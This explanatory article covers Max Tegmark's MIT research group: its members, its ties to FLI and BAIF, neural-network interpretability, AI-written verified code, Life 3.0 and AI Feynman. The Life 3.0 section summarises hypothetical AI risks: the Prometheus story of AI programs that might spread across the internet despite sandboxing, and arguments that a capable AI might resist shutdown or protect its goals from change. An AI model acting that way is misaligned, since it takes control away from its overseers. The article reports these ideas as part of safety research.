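# Max Tegmark's MIT research group, from physics-inspired machine learning to interpretability and provably safe AI

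## Who Tegmark is and what his group does

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before turning to artificial intelligence in the 2010s. He now leads a small MIT group with two connected interests: finding out what trained neural networks compute, and getting AI to write software along with a proof that it is correct. The public knows him better as the author of the 2017 book *Life 3.0* and as a campaigner whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs.

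Tegmark is from Stockholm and earned degrees in economics and then physics before leaving Sweden in 1990. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, held research posts in Munich and Princeton, received tenure at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003 and moved to MIT in September 2004. His field was precision cosmology, which MIT's profile *Max Tegmark* describes as combining theory with new measurements to put tight limits on models of the universe and their free parameters. He still takes part in one cosmology collaboration, HERA, but he now works mainly on what the profile calls "the physics of intelligence", which uses techniques from physics to understand brains and AI systems.

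### The group at MIT

Max Tegmark is a professor of physics at MIT. According to the Future of Life Institute's biography *Max Tegmark*, he does his research in two MIT centres. One combines AI with fundamental physics, and the other, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, studies natural and artificial intelligence together. His students often work across departments. For example, Leo Yao and Max Tan, who wrote master's theses under him in 2026, both had first degrees combining physics and computing and submitted their theses to the department of electrical engineering and computer science.

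The group has always been small. An older list on its web page, headed Tegmark AI Safety Group, has six names: Tegmark, the doctoral students Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud, David Baek and Josh Engels, and the master's student Subhash Kantamneni. Kantamneni was still at MIT in April 2025, when SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025) reported that Berkeley had accepted him for a doctorate. A year later the names were mostly different. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, thanks fellow lab members Baek, Ionel Chiosa and Yao, and mentions weekly lunches. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, thanks Baek, Tan and Chiosa, and says Liu mentored him as an undergraduate. Both theses date from May 2026, so the membership may have changed since.

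The group's research focus changed along with its members. The older web page lists the main focus as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. Both 2026 theses are about AI systems that write programs with proofs. Baek's name is on the old list and in both theses.

### Two organisations that are not the group

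Tegmark has co-founded several non-profits, and two of them work on subjects so close to the MIT group's that readers easily confuse them with the group.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark chairs, is a campaign and grant-making body. Jaan Tallinn, Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran it at first. It now has more than 20 full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking, according to its *About us* page. Its concerns include biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. FLI drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of norms for AI governance, produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and set up a $25 million grant programme on existential risk. Its open letters and safety grades for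 AI companies are separate from the MIT group's research, and the group's papers are not FLI policy.

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) is younger and more technical. Tegmark founded it with Chita-Tegmark, his wife and a researcher at Tufts University, as Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) reports. It employs specialists in formal verification and builds tools for them. According to a job advertisement that Helia posted for the foundation, its core idea is to take what a neural network has learned, put it into "AI-written verified code", and deploy that code instead of the network. The foundation's largest public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

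Here the boundary between BAIF and the MIT group is less clear. *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write code with proofs. Eight of its thirteen authors are listed under BAIF and five under MIT, including Tegmark, Chiosa and Tan. Yao credits collaborators at the foundation with building the benchmark on which his thesis is based. The summary of Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) attributes the work on Signal to "his team", although it is a BAIF project. The distinction matters when judging the MIT group's record, because the interpretability papers are the university's, while the verification work since 2025 is largely joint and some of it belongs to the foundation alone.

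### Neural networks, and why their weights explain so little

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input, whether an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers $x$. In the simplest useful design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the network computes

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2 .$$

Each entry of $h$ belongs to one node in the middle, or "hidden", layer. The node multiplies every input number by a weight (a row of the table $W_1$), adds the results and a constant from $b_1$, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. Researchers call the numbers in $h$ activations, and the network computes them internally for each input. Practical networks stack many such layers and add other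 kinds, but researchers still have only weights and activations to examine.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The engineer supplies examples with known answers, measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers, and averages this error into a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss fastest, and the training program takes a small step that way:

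$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It then repeats this, often millions of times.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a network could reach it by storing the answers. Researchers therefore test whether the network also succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, which they call generalisation. A network that has trained on half of all the sums of two numbers below 100 and gets the other half right has presumably learned something about addition. But its score doesn't show what it has learned, or whether it would still work on numbers above 100.

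Large language models are made by the same procedure. As Yao summarises it, developers first train the model on text from much of the public internet to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. The resulting model continues text but does not answer questions, so they train it further, commonly against a second model that scores its replies as human raters would. Newer methods also reward correct final answers without specifying how the model should reason towards them. Developers do not write the model's internal rules at any stage.

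This is why people speak of a black box, though the phrase is slightly misleading, because anyone who has the model can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication. But the weights carry no labels, and a single weight means nothing by itself. Swapping two hidden nodes in the MLP above, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the tables of numbers but not the function. A layer of 1,000 nodes has 1,000 factorial such arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. If $\sigma$ replaces negatives with zero, multiplying everything coming into a node by ten and dividing everything going out by ten also leaves the output unchanged. So whether a certain weight is 0.3 or 3 may be an accident of the random starting values.

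Another problem is that repeating the arithmetic gives the output for only one input at a time. It does not establish claims about all inputs, such as "this model never recommends a lethal dose", which are the kind that matter for safety. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a description between the raw numbers and the outward behaviour, one that explains which activations stand for what and which steps the network carries out on them.

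### Formal verification, with one small program

Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. A programmer can read the code but still checks it mainly by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to check them all. Bugs survive among the untested inputs, and Bursuc and colleagues cite Shellshock, a security hole in the Bash command shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

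Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on all inputs, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The specification states precisely and formally what the program must do or must never do. Bursuc and colleagues give the small example of adding two whole numbers written as lists of binary digits, lowest digit first. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the specification is this.

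```
value([])         = 0
value(d :: rest)  = d + 2 * value(rest)

if    every digit of a and of b is 0 or 1
then  every digit of add(a, b) is 0 or 1
and   value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)
```

The first two lines fix which number a list stands for (`d :: rest` is a list whose first digit is `d`). The list `[1,1]` stands for 1 + 2 = 3, and `[1,0,1]` for 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The remaining lines give the requirement. They do not prescribe a method, and the benchmark leaves a hole where the program belongs. School addition with a carry `c` will fill it:

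```
add(a, b)              = addc(a, b, 0)
addc([], [], c)        = [c]
addc(x :: a, y :: b, c) = (s mod 2) :: addc(a, b, s div 2)
                         where s = x + y + c
```

If one list runs out first, the program treats its missing digits as 0. For 3 + 5 it returns `[0,0,0,1]`, which stands for 8.

Now for the proof. The claim is that the value of `addc(a, b, c)` always equals value(a) + value(b) + c. When both lists are empty the result is `[c]`, with value c, and the claim holds. Otherwise suppose that it already holds for the shorter lists that remain after removing the first digits. The value of the result is then

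$$(s \bmod 2) + 2\,\big(\mathrm{value}(a) + \mathrm{value}(b) + \lfloor s/2 \rfloor\big) = s + 2\,\mathrm{value}(a) + 2\,\mathrm{value}(b),$$

because any whole number equals its remainder on division by two plus twice its half rounded down. Since $s = x + y + c$, that is the value of the first full list plus the value of the second plus the carry. The lists shrink at every step, so the argument covers lists of every length. Starting with a carry of 0 gives the required sum. The output digits are valid too, as a remainder on division by two is always 0 or 1 and the last carry never exceeds 1.

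Suppose the programmer had written `[]` instead of `[c]` in the second line. The program would return 0 for 3 + 5, but it would still get 1 + 2 right, along with every other sum that fits into the longer of the two lists, so a careless set of tests could miss the mistake. Trying to prove the program correct would expose it, because the first step of the proof would require c to be 0 in every case, which is false.

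A proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof is valid, would reject the attempt there. Lean, one of the systems the group uses, is built around such a checker and lets the author write the proof step by step. Dafny and Verus attach the specification to ordinary-looking code and leave the routine logic to an automatic solver. Tan explains that this makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

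The guarantee covers only what the specification states. `[0,0,0,1,0]` also stands for 8, so a program that added useless zeros to every answer would pass, as would one that took a year to run. Writing good specifications is hard even for experts. Tan mentions a project in advanced mathematics where stating the key theorem in Lean took a team a month. Proofs also take a lot of work, and in published projects they often run to between three and ten lines for each line of code. Programmers have verified a C compiler and the core of an operating system this way, but most software has not been verified. The group's recent work is a bet that AI can take over the proving. In slides for BAIF, Tegmark (2026), *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, divides the work this way: people write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

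### Diagnose, improve, guarantee

The Tegmark AI Safety Group lists three reasons on its web page for studying the insides of neural networks, each much more ambitious than the last: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it.

Diagnosis requires only a partial understanding of the network. A tool that used a model's activations to detect when its output asserts a sentence the model treats as false would be useful even if it sometimes made mistakes. To improve a network, the group wants to extract the knowledge it acquired in training, and to do so automatically, since no one can work through billions of weights by hand. A guarantee requires extracting that knowledge and then rebuilding it, along with the network's algorithms, in a form that can be formally verified. The rebuilt program, with its proof, would then do the network's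 job.

In one talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested that this might become manageable for language models if researchers separated the algorithms, which he takes to be a small part of the model, from its enormous store of facts, and proved things only about the algorithms. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the ambition to artificial general intelligence, which they wanted people to build so that it provably satisfies human-specified requirements.

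Tegmark gives his reason for aiming so high on the Future of Life Institute's page *Max Tegmark*. He writes that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, because "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". The adding program shows the appeal of this approach. A person can check its proof without knowing who wrote the code, or how clever or honest the writer was, so people could in principle rely on code from an AI far more capable than any human. But addition could be specified in a few lines because everyone agrees on what it is. Nobody has yet written such a specification for "beneficial", and the extraction that would have to come first is also still a research problem for large language models.

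## 2014–2017: What Life 3.0 argued about intelligence and safety

Tegmark was organising people around AI safety before he had done much research on AI. In 2014, the year he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, he wrote an opinion piece about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The New York Times rejected the piece, and the Huffington Post published it. In January 2015 the institute held a conference for leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Over 8,000 people signed the resulting open letter, urging the field to aim for beneficial intelligence and not just more intelligence. Tegmark (2017) tells this story in *Life 3.0* and says he wrote the book to bring people outside the field into the discussion. Although it is a popular book, it makes definite claims about intelligence, neural networks and danger, and his group's later research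 is relevant to several of them.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He keeps the definition broad because, as he explains in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract published in Scientific American, requiring cells might rule out intelligent machines from the start. In his terms, an organism's hardware is its body, and its software is the knowledge and algorithms it uses to decide what to do. He then sorts living things by how much of each they can redesign.

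Tegmark classes bacteria as Life 1.0 because evolution fixes both their hardware and their software. A bacterium that swims towards sugar follows a rule in its DNA and never learns a better one. Humans are Life 2.0 because they learn much of their software after birth. In the Ask Biologist interview *Life 3.0*, Tegmark compared learning English to installing a module in his brain. He estimates in the book that the brain's connections store about 100 terabytes and human DNA only about a gigabyte, so nobody could be born knowing what an adult knows. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would also redesign its hardware. The boundaries are fuzzy, and Tegmark suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

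Some reviewers disliked the scheme itself. Wyatt (2020), in *Life 3.0 Max Tegmark Book Review*, objected that Tegmark conceives of life in purely mechanistic terms. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, questioned placing natural life and machines on a single evolutionary ladder, with Life 3.0 as the "final upgrade". Tegmark says in the book that he doesn't claim his definitions are better than anyone else's, and only wants readers to know what he means by a word. That is a fair answer for the safety argument, which doesn't depend on machines being alive. It is a weaker answer to Impett, because "upgrade" implies praise and Tegmark writes about Life 3.0 as life finally becoming master of its own destiny.

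The economist Robin Hanson also objected, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that *Life 3.0* contains little about redesigning hardware, its supposed subject, and is really about a "singularity" in which AI improves very fast. He is largely right, since the arguments that matter for safety are about intelligence and goals, and an AI that only rewrote its own software would raise the same problems.

### Intelligence that does not depend on the material

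Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Since there are many possible goals, no single number like an IQ can measure it. If one program plays only chess and another plays only Go, neither is more intelligent than the other. A third program is more intelligent than both if it does at least as well as they do at every goal and better at one or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. The definition of intelligence applies whether or not the goals are good, and no matter whose they are. A household robot with no goals of its own would count as intelligent if it could shop for and cook the dinner its owner asked for.

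Tegmark thinks machines can have this ability because of substrate independence, the claim that memory, computation and learning do not depend on the material that carries them out. Memory needs only something with several stable states. He imagines a ball on a surface with valleys at √2 and π. Someone who remembers only that π is about 3 can put the ball down at 3, and it will roll to 3.14159. If the surface is soft clay and people keep putting the ball at their favourite numbers, its weight will gradually dig valleys there, which is a simple kind of learning.

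For computation he relies on a theorem about a component called a NAND gate. The gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Three switches, a battery and an electromagnet are enough to build one: when both input switches are closed, the magnet pulls open the third switch, which gives the output. Computer chips use transistors instead. The other basic operations of logic follow from it:

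```
NOT A    =  A NAND A
A AND B  =  (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B)
A OR B   =  (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)
```

NOT, AND and OR gates, which can all be built from NAND gates, can compute any function that assigns an output bit to every combination of input bits. For each combination whose output should be 1, an engineer uses NOT and AND to make a circuit that recognises only that combination, then joins the circuits with OR. So anything that can be arranged into enough NAND gates can compute any such function, whether it is made of silicon or switches. Simple neural networks have a similar property. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that they can approximate any function as accurately as one likes, given enough nodes.

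These results support the modest conclusion that no known law restricts intelligence to biological matter. They don't show that a network of practical size can do a given job, or that training will find the right weights. Tegmark says this puzzled him enough to write a paper about it with his students Henry Lin and David Rolnick. His short essay *Substrate-Independence* (2017) also describes conscious experience, like waves and computation, as largely independent of the material it occurs in. No theorem about logic gates establishes this claim about consciousness, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

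Tegmark insists in *Life 3.0* that machine translation systems do not understand what they are saying, although Google's had improved dramatically in 2016 and he admits to feeling deflated when a machine out-translates him. Such a system might represent each word by a list of a thousand numbers and learn that "king" differs from "queen" roughly as "husband" differs from "wife". In his view, it never connects the words to anything real and has no idea that there is a physical world "with space, time and matter". This claim can be tested on a network's activations, and his own group tested it on language models in 2023.

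### Four areas of safety research

People have mostly made technology safe by learning from accidents. After enough disastrous fires, for example, they invented fire extinguishers and fire departments. Tegmark argues that this approach fails once a single accident can do more harm than all the good the technology has done. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could reach that point, and engineers would then have to prevent the first accident. He divides the necessary research into four areas and illustrates them mostly with failures of ordinary software.

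Verification means making sure that software meets its requirements. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket exploded 37 seconds after launch because a number in its software was too big for the 16 bits set aside for it. Validation means checking that the requirements were the right ones. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs sent share prices to absurd values for about half an hour, although none of the programs had malfunctioned. Their designers had assumed, for example, that a share with a reported price of one cent was worth one cent. In the adding program described earlier, verification would catch the missing carry, and validation would include finding out whether anyone minds useless zeros at the end of the answer.

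Control is a human operator's ability to monitor a system and change what it does. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant thought a warning light meant that a valve had closed. The light only showed that a signal had been sent to close it, and the valve was stuck open. Security is protection against deliberate attack. Tegmark cites the Shellshock flaw in Bash, which he calls Bashdoor, as an example. He expects AI to help both attackers and defenders, and in 2017 he saw little sign that the defenders were winning.

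Tegmark spends one paragraph of this chapter on proving software correct. He mentions seL4, an operating system core that its developers had proved meets a formal specification, and HACMS, a set of high-assurance software tools funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. He writes that such tools need to become powerful and easy enough for wide use, and that verification gets harder when the software is an AI whose behaviour changes as it learns. He adds that AI can help automate verification. This is the closest the chapter comes to the group's recent work, though seL4 is a poor example of that work because human experts wrote its proof.

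The chapter contains even less about looking inside neural networks. Tegmark raises the problem mainly in a discussion of robot judges, a topic that Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) highlighted. Such judges would not be affected by hunger. Tegmark cites a disputed study in which Israeli judges denied about 35% of parole requests just after breakfast and over 85% just before lunch. His concern is the "inscrutability" of neural networks. He argues that defendants who ask why they were convicted deserve a better answer than that a system was trained on a lot of data and this is what it decided. He writes that researchers don't fully understand how these networks learn or why they sometimes fail, but he offers no method for finding out. His main discussion of AI safety engineering also doesn't include the plan that later guided his group, which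 was to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that someone could verify.

*Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a company's "Omega Team" builds an AI called Prometheus, which writes programs that earn money by doing small online jobs. The team can't fully understand these programs and worries that one of them might spread itself across the internet. It therefore confines each program to a simulated computer with one input and one output, and wipes the program's memory after every task. Tegmark's thinking later changed, and he proposed that people in this position should demand a proof along with the code.

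### Why the wrong goals are dangerous

Tegmark says that the real risk is competence rather than malice. People who build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants, but they will flood any anthill in the valley. In the same way, a superintelligent AI could do terrible harm without hating anyone or being conscious. He counts anything as having a goal if its behavior is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, and whether it feels anything makes no difference to the person it is chasing.

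Tegmark argues that if intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, a superintelligence is better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs, so it will win when those goals conflict. He invites doubters to try beating a good chess program. The AI would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to act for it.

I'm less sure about one premise, namely that an advanced AI would have a stable goal to pursue in the first place.

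Tegmark's own account of people gives reason to doubt the argument. He writes that evolution equipped them with rules of thumb, such as eating when hungry, and that human behaviour strictly speaking has no single well-defined goal. A trained network might be similar. The argument would then be less tidy, but the network would not necessarily be safe, because muddled goals can also do damage.

The faster AI progresses, the less time people would have to correct a mistake. Prometheus redesigns itself repeatedly in a single day, and Hanson rejected this part of the scenario. In his model, AI ability comes from many specialised parts and small improvements, so no single project gets far ahead of the others. Tegmark's scenario is more plausible if most of that ability comes from one general learning method. He points to a DeepMind system that practised 49 Atari games and outplayed human testers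 on 29 of them. That is evidence for a general method, but learning Atari games is a much simpler task than designing better AI. Tegmark doesn't claim that the fast scenarios are the most likely, but he thinks people should study them unless they can show that such scenarios are extremely unlikely.

### Learn, adopt, retain

Tegmark splits the problem of aligning an AI's goals with human ones into three parts, all of them unsolved when he wrote. The AI must first learn our goals. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible and the car obeys literally, the passenger will arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". People leave most of their wishes unstated, so the AI has to infer them from behaviour. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's values from their choices. A single observation proves little, because a firefighter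 who runs into a burning house may want to save a child or may just want to get warm. A very large number of observations might rule out the implausible explanations.

Understanding someone's goals is different from adopting them. Tegmark thinks there may be only a short period in which people can give an AI their goals, because early on it is too simple to understand them and later it may be powerful enough to refuse. Children take years to pass between these stages, but a rapidly improving AI might take days or hours. Some researchers therefore work on corrigibility, which means designing an AI that doesn't resist when people switch it off and change its goals.

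Finally, the AI must retain the goals as it improves itself. Tegmark takes up a 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro, later his co-author on provably safe systems, that almost any final goal gives an AI reason to become more capable and to protect that goal from change. A person would likewise refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their family. Tegmark doubts that this is enough to keep goals stable, because an AI that gets smarter also revises its model of the world and may not keep its old goal when it does. Humans are a precedent, since their brains evolved to help copy their genes, yet they now use contraception.

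Publishers Weekly found it awkward that Tegmark called for research on controlling superintelligent machines while conceding that control would be almost impossible. The two positions are compatible if the research comes first, because the period for giving an AI its goals is short and the methods would need to be ready before it begins.

### Twelve futures, and where Tegmark takes sides

Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes. In five, people live alongside or under advanced AI: a libertarian utopia, an egalitarian utopia, a benevolent dictator, a protector god that intervenes sparingly, and a gatekeeper that only prevents anyone from building a rival superintelligence. In a sixth, the "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use what it invents. In three others, AI replaces humanity as conquerors, replaces it as worthy descendants, or keeps a few people as a zookeeper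 would. The last three are a permanent surveillance state, a return to simpler technology, and self-destruction.

Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* described the book as mostly about ways a superintelligence might be horrible to us. The book's list of twelve futures doesn't really support that, because an AI clearly mistreats people in only two of them, or three for readers who object to the "descendants" future. Tegmark asks readers which future they prefer, without choosing one himself, and directs them to a website to discuss it. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called this attitude noble but naive.

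Tegmark is more definite about work. He retells an old argument in which one horse worries about the car and another reassures it that horses will find new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions. But the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), his review of the book for Nature, Russell found this analysis compelling but asked what kind of economy people should aim for when machines do most of the work. Tegmark proposes sharing the wealth, perhaps through a basic income, and finding purpose in friends, hobbies and communities. These proposals address how people might cope but leave most of Russell's question unanswered.

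Tegmark also argues that safety research might take decades and should therefore start well before anyone knows when human-level AI will arrive. He compares this to buying home insurance without expecting a fire. At a party in 2015, he heard Larry Page of Google argue that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people let it be free. Tegmark thinks a good outcome takes work. He also disagrees with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told him he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. In response to such sceptics, Tegmark recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The researchers in Puerto Rico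 gave a median guess of 2055 for the arrival of human-level AI.

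## 2016–2021: Physics methods applied to machine learning

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark mentions the puzzle of how neural networks with only thousands or millions of weights can tell cats from dogs quite well. A greyscale picture with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. An arbitrary rule for classifying these pictures would need a separate probability for each form, but the universe contains only about $10^{78}$ atoms. The 1989 approximation theorem doesn't explain how such small networks succeed, because it sets no limit on network size.

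In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick proposed an explanation based on physics. "Cheap" here means using few parameters. They argued that the functions people want to learn are a tiny fraction of all functions, and that the laws of physics make these functions simple in ways that suit neural networks.

### Why a small network can be enough

Let $x$ be the data, such as the pixels of a picture, and $y$ the label, such as "cat". Lin and colleagues define

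$$H_y(x) = -\ln p(x \mid y), \qquad \mu_y = -\ln p(y),$$

so that $H_y(x)$ is large when $x$ would be an unlikely picture of a $y$. Physicists call this quantity a Hamiltonian and think of it as an energy. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-H_y(x)-\mu_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-H_{y'}(x)-\mu_{y'}}}.$$

The last layer of a classifying network usually does this exponentiating and dividing, so the rest of the network only has to compute $H_y$. The question is then why $H_y$ should be easy to compute.

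One can write $H_y$ as a polynomial in the $n$ input numbers. In physics its degree is usually between 2 and 4, even for the standard model of particle physics. Physics is also local: things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so nearly all terms that multiply distant variables are zero. Where the same law holds at every place or time, many of the remaining coefficients must be equal. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with $n$ successive air pressures from a microphone. A general power series has infinitely many coefficients. Restricting it to degree 2 leaves $(n+1)(n+2)/2$, or 501,501 for 1,000 readings. By their count, locality reduces this to $2n$, or 2,000, and symmetry in time reduces it to 3.

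To compute a polynomial, a network must be able to multiply, although its nodes only add numbers and apply a fixed function $\sigma$. Four nodes are enough for two numbers:

$$uv \approx \frac{[\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)]-[\sigma(w)+\sigma(-w)]}{4\,\sigma''(0)}, \qquad t=u+v,\quad w=u-v.$$

Near zero, any smooth $\sigma$ is roughly a constant plus linear and quadratic terms. The constants and linear terms cancel in this sum, and the quadratic terms add up to a multiple of $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2$, which equals $4uv$. The approximation improves as $u$ and $v$ shrink, so the first layer can scale the inputs down and the last layer can scale the product back up.

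Multiplying $n$ numbers shows why depth matters. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, using about $4n$ nodes in $\log_2 n$ layers. A network with a single hidden layer needs $2^n$ nodes, one for every combination of signs in $\pm x_1 \pm x_2 \cdots \pm x_n$, so that the unwanted terms cancel. Lin and colleagues proved that no smaller single layer can reach arbitrary accuracy by this kind of scaling. For 32 numbers, the shallow network needs 4,294,967,296 nodes, while the $4n$ rule gives 128 for the deep one (the paper prints 160). The result applies to continuous numbers. A single node can multiply any number of bits, since their product is 1 only when their sum equals the number of bits.

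Lin and colleagues connect a network's depth to the sequence of steps that generates its data. In their cosmological example, about ten numbers describing the universe determine the pattern of its early density variations. That pattern shapes the radiation reaching a telescope, which records about $10^{12}$ numbers. Each step is fairly simple, and a network with enough layers can undo the steps one at a time.

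The argument is convincing for data from physics, but less so for images of things like cats. Lin and colleagues concede that a simple Hamiltonian can become complicated once some of the variables are missing from the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the interesting functions are those that recognise a dog from its pixels, and that low polynomial order doesn't account for them. It adds that human vision relies on more complicated statistics. The 2016 paper also doesn't cover how training finds good weights. It warns that the weights of a trained network may not reveal the underlying function even when that function is a simple polynomial, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to read knowledge directly from weights.

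### AI Feynman, worked through on Newton's law

If the laws of physics have these simplifying properties, a program can look for them in data and use them to recover a law. Udrescu and Tegmark built such a program at MIT and described it in *AI Feynman* (2019). It performs symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that reproduces a table of numbers, not only a numerical fit. Kepler did this by hand for the orbit of Mars, working for four years and failing about 40 times before he tried an ellipse.

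Finding the right formula is difficult because there are so many possible ones. AI Feynman writes each formula as a string of symbols for variables, constants and operations. An alphabet of 14 symbols gives about 290 billion strings of length ten, though not all are valid formulas, and each further symbol multiplies the number by 14. Trying them all in order of length would eventually succeed, but for many laws it would take longer than the age of the universe, so the program first tries to shrink the problem.

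Newton's law of gravitation shows how. The program receives a table with the force $F$ and nine inputs: the constant $G$, two masses, and three coordinates for each of two bodies. It does not know the formula

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2},$$

where $\Delta x = x_2-x_1$ is the gap between the two bodies along the first axis, and $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ are the gaps along the other two.

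It begins with dimensional analysis. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can combine the nine inputs into six ratios without units, which we can write as

$$a=\tfrac{m_2}{m_1},\quad b=\tfrac{x_2}{x_1},\quad c=\tfrac{y_2}{x_1},\quad d=\tfrac{y_1}{x_1},\quad e=\tfrac{z_2}{x_1},\quad f=\tfrac{z_1}{x_1}.$$

The quantity to explain becomes $R = F x_1^2/(G m_1^2)$, which has no units either.

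Next the program tries to fit a polynomial of degree four or less, which only requires solving linear equations, but this fails here because $R$ is a fraction. The program then tries short formulas by brute force, and these fail too.

The program now trains a neural network to predict $R$ from the six ratios, so that it can estimate $R$ at points missing from the table. For example, to test whether $R$ depends on $c$ and $d$ only through their difference, the program adds the same amount to both and checks whether the network's output stays the same. The table would almost never contain two rows that differ in just this way. The output stays the same, within a tolerance of seven times the network's error, so the program replaces $c$ and $d$ with $g=c-d$. It finds the same symmetry in $e$ and $f$ and replaces them with $h=e-f$, which leaves four inputs.

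The program also tests for separability, that is, whether the function splits into two parts with no variables in common. If a function $q(u,v)$ is a product of one part in $u$ and another in $v$, then for any fixed values $u_0$ and $v_0$

$$q(u,v) = \frac{q(u,v_0)\,q(u_0,v)}{q(u_0,v_0)}.$$

The network can supply all four values. In this case the test shows that $a$ separates from the rest, so $R = A(a)\,B(b,g,h)$, and the program starts again from the beginning on each factor. The first is a polynomial, namely $a$ itself. The second isn't, but the program routinely tries simple transformations such as squares, logarithms and inverses, and the inverse of $B$ is the polynomial $b^2-2b+1+g^2+h^2$. Putting the pieces together gives

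$$R = \frac{a}{(b-1)^2+g^2+h^2},$$

and restoring the units turns this into Newton's law.

This took 5,975 seconds and a million rows of data, and the program could tolerate noise of only about one part in 100,000. The program recovered many simple laws in under a minute from ten rows, without needing the network.

### The scores against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark generated data from each of 100 equations in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, leaving out equations with derivatives or integrals. Their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations, and 93 when they withheld the units. Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection, recovered 71 according to their results section, but 68% according to their conclusions.

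The perfect score is limited evidence of how well AI Feynman handles new equations, because the researchers had improved the program and its settings on these same 100. They acknowledge this and treat the 100 as a training set. After fixing the settings, they chose 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks as a fairer test. AI Feynman recovered 18 of these and Eureqa recovered 3.

One of the two failures was the formula for the power that a pair of orbiting bodies radiates as gravitational waves. It separates into simpler factors, but a fifth power in the denominator made the network too inaccurate for the program to detect this, and brute force would have taken about two years. Brute force would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe on the other formula, partly because the program needed seven symbols to write $4\pi$. AI Feynman solved 66.7% of a further set of mostly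 arbitrary formulas, and Eureqa solved 48.9%. One would expect a smaller lead there, because such formulas often lack the symmetries that AI Feynman exploits.

All these formulas were already known. Udrescu and Tegmark wrote that they looked forward to the day when a computer, like Kepler, would discover a useful physics formula that nobody knew.

### A range of formulas instead of one

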